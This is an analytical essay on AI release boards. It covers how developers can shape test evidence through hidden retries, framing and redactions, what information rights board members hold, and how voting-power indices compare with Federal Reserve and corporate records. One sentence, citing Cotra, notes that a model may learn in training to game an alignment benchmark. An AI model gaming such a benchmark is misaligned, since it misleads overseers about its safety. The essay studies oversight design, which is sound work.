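In these models, the developer can't hide the result of a test it has run. In practice, it may be able to repeat a test until the AI model passes. Suppose all safe models pass a test and an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. One pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 60 to 94 per cent. But if the developer secretly allows itself up to five independent attempts and reports only a pass, an unsafe model gets through 41 per cent of the time, and the true chance of safety after a reported pass is only 79 per cent. Members would approve the model believing it was 94 per cent likely to be safe, but would refuse it if they knew about the other attempts.

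A complete record of tests would expose the hidden attempts, but it would not address a lenient test that the developer reports honestly. Letting somebody else design the test would remedy that.

### Advice without a vote

An advisory body without a vote can use evidence in the same way, to push towards either refusal or approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which scores 0 because it only makes recommendations, could do this.

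Suppose a chief executive releases any model that is more likely than not to be safe. Without advice, the executive would release all 100 models in the first example. Suppose also an advisory group that knows which models are unsafe and is extremely cautious. It could recommend against all 40 unsafe models and 40 of the 60 safe ones. A model it recommended against would then be only 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the executive would refuse it. The group would have stopped 80 releases, half of them safe, even though it has no veto.

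This influence disappears if the executive can check the evidence directly or if the group never reviews the model. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati's video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

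### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's directors had far more formal authority than an advisory group, but they too depended on what other people told them. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post that asks how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's models, mentions this board. For a director who could not test a model, the board's approval was important evidence that someone had checked it.

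Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises both incidents from Hagey's reporting. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

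Toner was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so her account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. If it is accurate, the directors' votes gave them little control over matters they didn't know to ask about. They had the same voting power whether the joint board had approved three enhancements or one. They discovered one discrepancy because a director asked for the documents and the other because an employee happened to speak up.

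### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

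METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

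Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that it had stronger evidence than it could publish, but they can't check most of that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so someone else with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

The earlier history of this estimate also shows how much a summary's wording can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

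Both phrases fit a figure of 1.97, but a board member could easily vote differently depending on which one they read. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and someone who had read only the public wording would have had less reason to suspect this.

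### A table of information rights

An auditor can record control over the evidence in a second table next to the index, showing who commissions tests, who sees the raw results, who can delay a decision to get more evidence, and who writes the summary.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that the answers can vary widely even with the same evaluator and company. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of access to the model to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

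The table compares that evaluation and the later acceleration assessment with the five-seat board, whose charter contains no clause on testing.

| Right | Five-seat board | Mythos 5.1 evaluation | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions tests | Developer | Anthropic for most, METR for a few | Anthropic collected the data, METR analysed it |
| Sees raw results | Developer | Anthropic; METR only for its own tests and the scores it received | Anthropic and METR, but not the public |
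| Can delay for more evidence | Any three members, by refusing | Anthropic's executives | No release was waiting |
| Writes the summary | Developer, in its application | METR, with Anthropic able to edit | METR, with Anthropic able to redact |

The board's members have equal voting scores, but the first column shows that the developer holds three of the four rights alone. An evaluator who wants another month of testing needs two allies to refuse the application. The founders could instead let any member postpone a vote once, for a fixed period. This would relieve some of the time pressure that Aghion and Tirole describe without changing any voting score.

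The entries should name a person or body wherever possible, because "the company" may mean an advisory group, a chief executive or a research team, and their interests can be very different. The entries should also include rights that nobody has used. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking their work. Even so, an evaluator who knows that a company can veto publication may write more cautiously from the start.

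Companies can protect their secrets with less control than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's description of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A release board could apply the same rule to the summary its members read or, better still, give members the confidential evidence too.

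### What independent testing and disclosure laws can change

Independent testing reduces the developer's control over the evidence, but the developer can respond by testing less. In the example with 100 models, suppose the evaluator adds its own test, which all safe models pass and which catches two-thirds of the unsafe ones. If the developer kept its original test, only 5 of the 15 unsafe models that pass it would also pass the evaluator's. But the evaluator's test alone would let through 60 safe models and about 13 unsafe ones, so a model that passes would have an 82 per cent chance of being safe. That is enough for approval, so the developer can drop its own test, and unsafe releases fall only from 15 to about 13. Founders should therefore set a minimum standard for the developer's tests when they add independent ones.

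The evaluator also has to test the version that the public will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify how well the safeguards worked in GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that a company has no obligation to listen to testers. A release board could solve the second problem by giving the evaluator a vote, but to solve the first it would also have to give the evaluator a right to delay the release.

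A government can instead have evidence but no vote. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that in June 2026 Altman urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department but not to require approval before release. The department could still influence developers and the public through what it published.

Independence from the developer is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says on its website that the companies it has worked with provide access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Even an unpaid evaluator needs a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model, so a charter that guarantees access would make the evaluator's vote more independent.

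An outside reviewer can also judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company framed the questions. A board member without research staff would probably have struggled to find these faults.

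Disclosure laws mainly counter concealment, and they make it riskier to misreport a test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets and some security information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow.

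The other members can also draw conclusions from what the developer withholds. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if a seller can prove its claims, sceptical buyers should assume the worst about whatever it leaves out, which pushes it to disclose everything. This works only if buyers know what the seller could have disclosed. If the board required the developer to register each test before running it, members could treat a missing result as a bad one.

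But requiring disclosure would change nothing in the first persuasion example, because members already know how the test works and see every result. It could even discourage a developer from running a revealing test, since it would have to publish the results. The board needs some control over which tests take place, as well as a right to see the results.

Better access also can't settle what the evidence means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' safety claims, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game the benchmark. Cotra wants the evidence to be open because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

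Anthropic defends confidentiality on the grounds that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Giving the board confidential access would only partly resolve the conflict between confidentiality and verification. Members could check the developer's claims, but the public would have to trust the members, much as readers of the acceleration assessment have to trust METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get that assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. The regulator on a release board might have similar legal powers. If so, those powers belong in the table of information rights, since they could give the regulator more influence than its one vote in five.

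## Checking the score against the board's decisions

Once the five-seat board has decided some applications, an analyst can look in its record for signs that a member has more influence than their score indicates, but the vote tallies alone won't be enough.

### What the board should record

A record of votes can miss a lot of influence, as it does in companies. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, notes that many fund managers with large shareholdings avoided voting as a matter of policy, and instead backed the management or put pressure on it privately. A shareholder with enough votes may control a company through informal contact, because the managers know how a vote at a meeting would go. Similarly, if a developer drops an application after a call from the regulator, the regulator has stopped a model without any vote.

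A release board should therefore record:

- applications that the developer withdrew, and models that it discussed with a member but never submitted, with the reasons
- each member's first position, in writing, before the members discuss the application
- every amendment or condition that a member asked for, and whether the developer accepted it
- the final votes, with each member's reasons and any outside pressure.

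First positions are especially useful because they show who changed their mind. Without them, a unanimous vote is weak evidence of influence. A five-to-nil vote could mean that all five members judged the evidence the same way, that four followed the evaluator, or that the developer filed only a model it knew would pass. Michigan Public (2026) makes a similar point about the US Federal Reserve, whose chair has always been in the majority on its interest-rate committee but doesn't necessarily dictate the decision.

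Publishing the record too soon could make board members less candid. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) studies the same committee but leaves out meetings after 1990, because the committee's 1993 decision to release transcripts made members less willing to dissent or express controversial views. A release board could keep first positions confidential for a few years and let an auditor see them earlier.

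### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the record shows, for each decision, whether the regulator could have changed the result by switching sides. If members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, an ordinary member is decisive 37.5 per cent of the time. A member who has a veto but needs two colleagues' votes to pass a proposal is decisive whenever at least two of the other four vote yes, which happens 68.75 per cent of the time.

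If a member's true rate is *p*, the standard error of the rate observed over *n* decisions is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

For an ordinary member and 20 decisions, this is about 11 percentage points. The two rates are 31 points apart, so 20 decisions are usually enough to distinguish them. An analyst who infers a veto whenever the member was decisive at least 11 times will wrongly attribute a veto to about 8 per cent of ordinary members and miss about 6 per cent of real vetoes.

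This test is unnecessary for a veto written into the charter. An unwritten veto, such as a regulator's threat to act against the developer's other products, is easiest to see when at least three of the other members initially support a model, the regulator opposes it, and the board rejects it. If each member is equally likely to support or oppose a model, independently of the others, the members start in these positions in 5 of every 32 decisions on average. The chance that they never do so in 20 decisions is about 3 per cent.

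Real members' votes are probably correlated. If all members share one unknown probability of voting yes, as Straffin assumes, the chance of no such case in 20 decisions rises to 12 per cent. If members are unanimous on 16 applications and vote as if by coin flip on the other four, the chance is 51 per cent, so an unwritten veto could easily go undetected.

The decisions may also resemble each other, for example if the developer files several versions of one model. If the correlation between any two decisions is 0.2, 20 decisions give only about as much information as four independent ones, and the standard error rises to 24 points. A board that votes separately on the training and release of four models a year makes eight decisions a year, so it would need two and a half years to make 20, and some of its members might leave before then.

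### Equal votes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has a much longer record. The committee has 12 voting members and decides by majority. Econlib's *The Fed needs a strong leader* points out that the chair has no more formal power than the other 11, so each member's Public Good Index is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) compiled the interest rate each member of the Federal Open Market Committee wanted between 1970 and 1978, when Arthur Burns was chair. They estimate that the chair had 40 to 50 per cent of the voting weight in the committee's decisions, about five or six times an equal share, though the other voting members also had an effect.

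Howes and colleagues used transcripts, usually 80 to 100 pages long, of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990. At least two research assistants read each transcript and noted what each participant wanted and why. The team then estimated how closely the committee's decisions followed each participant's preferred change in the interest rate. The latest figures come from a 2026 presentation of *How Monetary Policy Is Made*.

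| Participant | Change in the decision for each point of change preferred |
|---|---|
| Chair | 0.82 |
| Median voter, excluding the chair | 0.55 |
| Governor | 0.42 |
| Regional bank president with a vote | 0.39 |
| Regional bank president without a vote | 0.34 |

These figures measure more than influence. Non-voting presidents would score zero on any power index, yet their figure is nearly as high as that of voting presidents. Some of this may be real influence, since they take part in the discussion, but much of it probably arises because everyone sees the same forecasts and wants similar changes. The chair's lead over the others is therefore more informative than the 0.82 itself.

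The transcripts also show more disagreement than the votes do. On average, about 18 per cent of participants wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the one the committee chose, but voting members dissented only 8 per cent of the time. Even a disagreement of a full point made dissent only about 6 percentage points more likely. Members' influence fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after they dissented. Howes and colleagues suggest that this may be a punishment, or that members dissent when they already expect to lose future arguments.

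Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, argue instead that the chair's proposals pass because the chair designs them to pass. In their model, the chair proposes a rate, and if the committee rejects it, the median member may get a chance to make a counter-proposal. The more likely that chance is, the more the chair has to compromise. They fitted the model to decisions from 1974 to 2008, and for each of the five chairs in that period it fitted better than a model in which the chair dictates the rate.

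They also doubt that the positions in the transcripts are true preferences, since a chair may already have adjusted them to what the others will accept. This is a serious problem for the 0.82, because a chair who compromised before speaking would look like one who got what they wanted. The chair clearly has more influence than an equal vote would suggest, but it is less clear how close this comes to dictatorship. A release board could reduce the problem by collecting first positions before members know each other's views, although a member who expects to negotiate may still adjust its answer.

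A chair's influence also varies between central banks. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2014), in *Power‐Sharing in Monetary Policy Committees*, found that the governor had little influence over other members at the Bank of England but a lot at Sweden's Riksbank. Using a different model of the Riksbank, Chappell and McGregor (2018), in *Committee decision-making at Sweden's Riksbank*, found that members tended to defer to the perceived consensus. Even with a record of individual preferences, it can be hard to tell whether members are following the leader or the consensus.

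The Federal Reserve evidence is a reason not to treat equal a priori power as equal influence. It can't show whether the Public Good Index is better or worse than the alternatives, because all of these indices give each of the 12 members the same score.

### Control of British companies

Researchers can test one power index against another when votes are unequal and there is independent evidence of who has power. Leech compared the indices with expert opinion about how large a stake usually gives control, using the shareholdings of 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986. None of the companies had a majority shareholder. The London Stock Exchange, for example, defined a controlling shareholding as 30 per cent or more of the votes.

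Leech concluded that the index of the largest shareholder should almost always be close to 1 for a shareholder with more than 30 per cent of the shares, often for one with 20 to 30 per cent, and almost never for one with less than 15 per cent. The next table counts the companies in which the index was above 0.9. Its ranges come from two extreme assumptions about shareholdings too small to appear in the data.

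| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik above 0.9 | Banzhaf above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 3–4 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 14–15 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 7–14 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

Sun Life and Liberty show how differently the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices respond to a large rival shareholder. The largest shareholder held about 22 per cent of Sun Life and about 23 per cent of Liberty. The second-largest held only 3.5 per cent at Sun Life, but almost exactly as much as the largest at Liberty. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index was at least 98 per cent at Sun Life and 20 to 23 per cent at Liberty, while its Shapley–Shubik index differed only slightly, at about 28 and 25 per cent.

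Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose but not the Banzhaf index, which is a little generous. The Banzhaf index was above 0.9 in only about two-thirds of the companies where the largest holding exceeded 30 per cent, although some of the exceptions had a strong second shareholder, which justifies a lower score. The expert opinions are also rules of thumb, based partly on American companies in the 1920s, not observations of who controlled these 444 companies.

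Leech did not calculate the Public Good index. Only a dictator can score above 1/2 on this index, and no company in the sample had one, so the largest shareholder's score could never be close to 1. The index would therefore fail Leech's criteria for large holdings, even though Leech treats the result of a shareholder vote as a public good, the kind of outcome Holler had in mind.

A five-seat board has little in common with a company with thousands of small shareholders, so the result matters mainly for large boards with weighted votes.

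### Coin flips and real elections

The Banzhaf index did well in the company study, but its usual interpretation as a probability assumes that members vote as if by independent coin flips. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption on election results. If it were true, the winning margin as a share of the vote would be proportional to *n*^−0.5 for *n* voters, so large electorates would have much closer elections than small ones.

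In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the exponent that best fitted the results by state was −0.16. Exponents for US legislative elections and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. The coin-flip assumption therefore makes voters in large states look more powerful than they are.

To find out why, Gelman and colleagues removed national swings from the presidential results and reassigned congressional districts to states at random. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters decided by independent coin flips. That assumption fails for the real results because the same events sway many voters at once.

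The square-root pattern concerns large electorates, so this finding doesn't show how inaccurate the Banzhaf index is for a board of five. But the cause is probably present on such a board too.

Coin flips are also a poor assumption when the threshold is high, because the number of yes votes is then unlikely to be close to it. In 2026, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, proposed assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the share of votes required. If the five-seat board required four votes, this would raise a member's chance of being critical from 25 to 41 per cent. De Raaij and colleagues leave open which index the evidence supports, if any, and call the question contentious.

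None of this counts directly against the Public Good index, which doesn't depend on how often members vote yes. But the index also doesn't predict voting patterns, so unlike the laboratory bargaining experiments, elections can't test it.

### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose the five-seat board's decision matches the regulator's first position in 17 of its first 20 cases. An ordinary member whose colleagues vote independently would match about 14 times on average, and 17 or more times about 9 per cent of the time, so chance could explain the regulator's record even if it has only a fifth of the power. The analyst should report the 9 per cent figure first, and then check four other explanations.

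| Explanation | Sign in the record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong encoding | A model fails with three yes votes, or passes with two | Correct the list of winning coalitions and recalculate |
| Hidden bloc | Two members often start with different positions but always vote together | Recalculate with the two as one player |
| Proposal power | Approved applications stay close to one member's draft, whoever votes for them | Keep the score and report who can propose and amend |
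| Control of evidence | Members change position after one member's briefing, or when outside test results arrive | Keep the score and report it with the table of information rights |

Checking the encoding first makes sense because a single clear case can prove it wrong. Testing the other explanations takes a pattern across several decisions, and more than one explanation may fit it. Two members who always end up voting together may be a bloc, or one may be good at persuading the other, so the analyst should also check the register of seats. The dispute about the Federal Reserve's chair shows that even hundreds of meetings may not be enough to tell whether members defer to the chair or the chair is skilled at proposing what they will accept.

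If the cause remains unclear, the report should list the explanations that still fit and the evidence that would distinguish between them. The analyst should not make the scores match past decisions by adjusting the members' votes in the model, because the result would describe the current members' behaviour rather than the charter.
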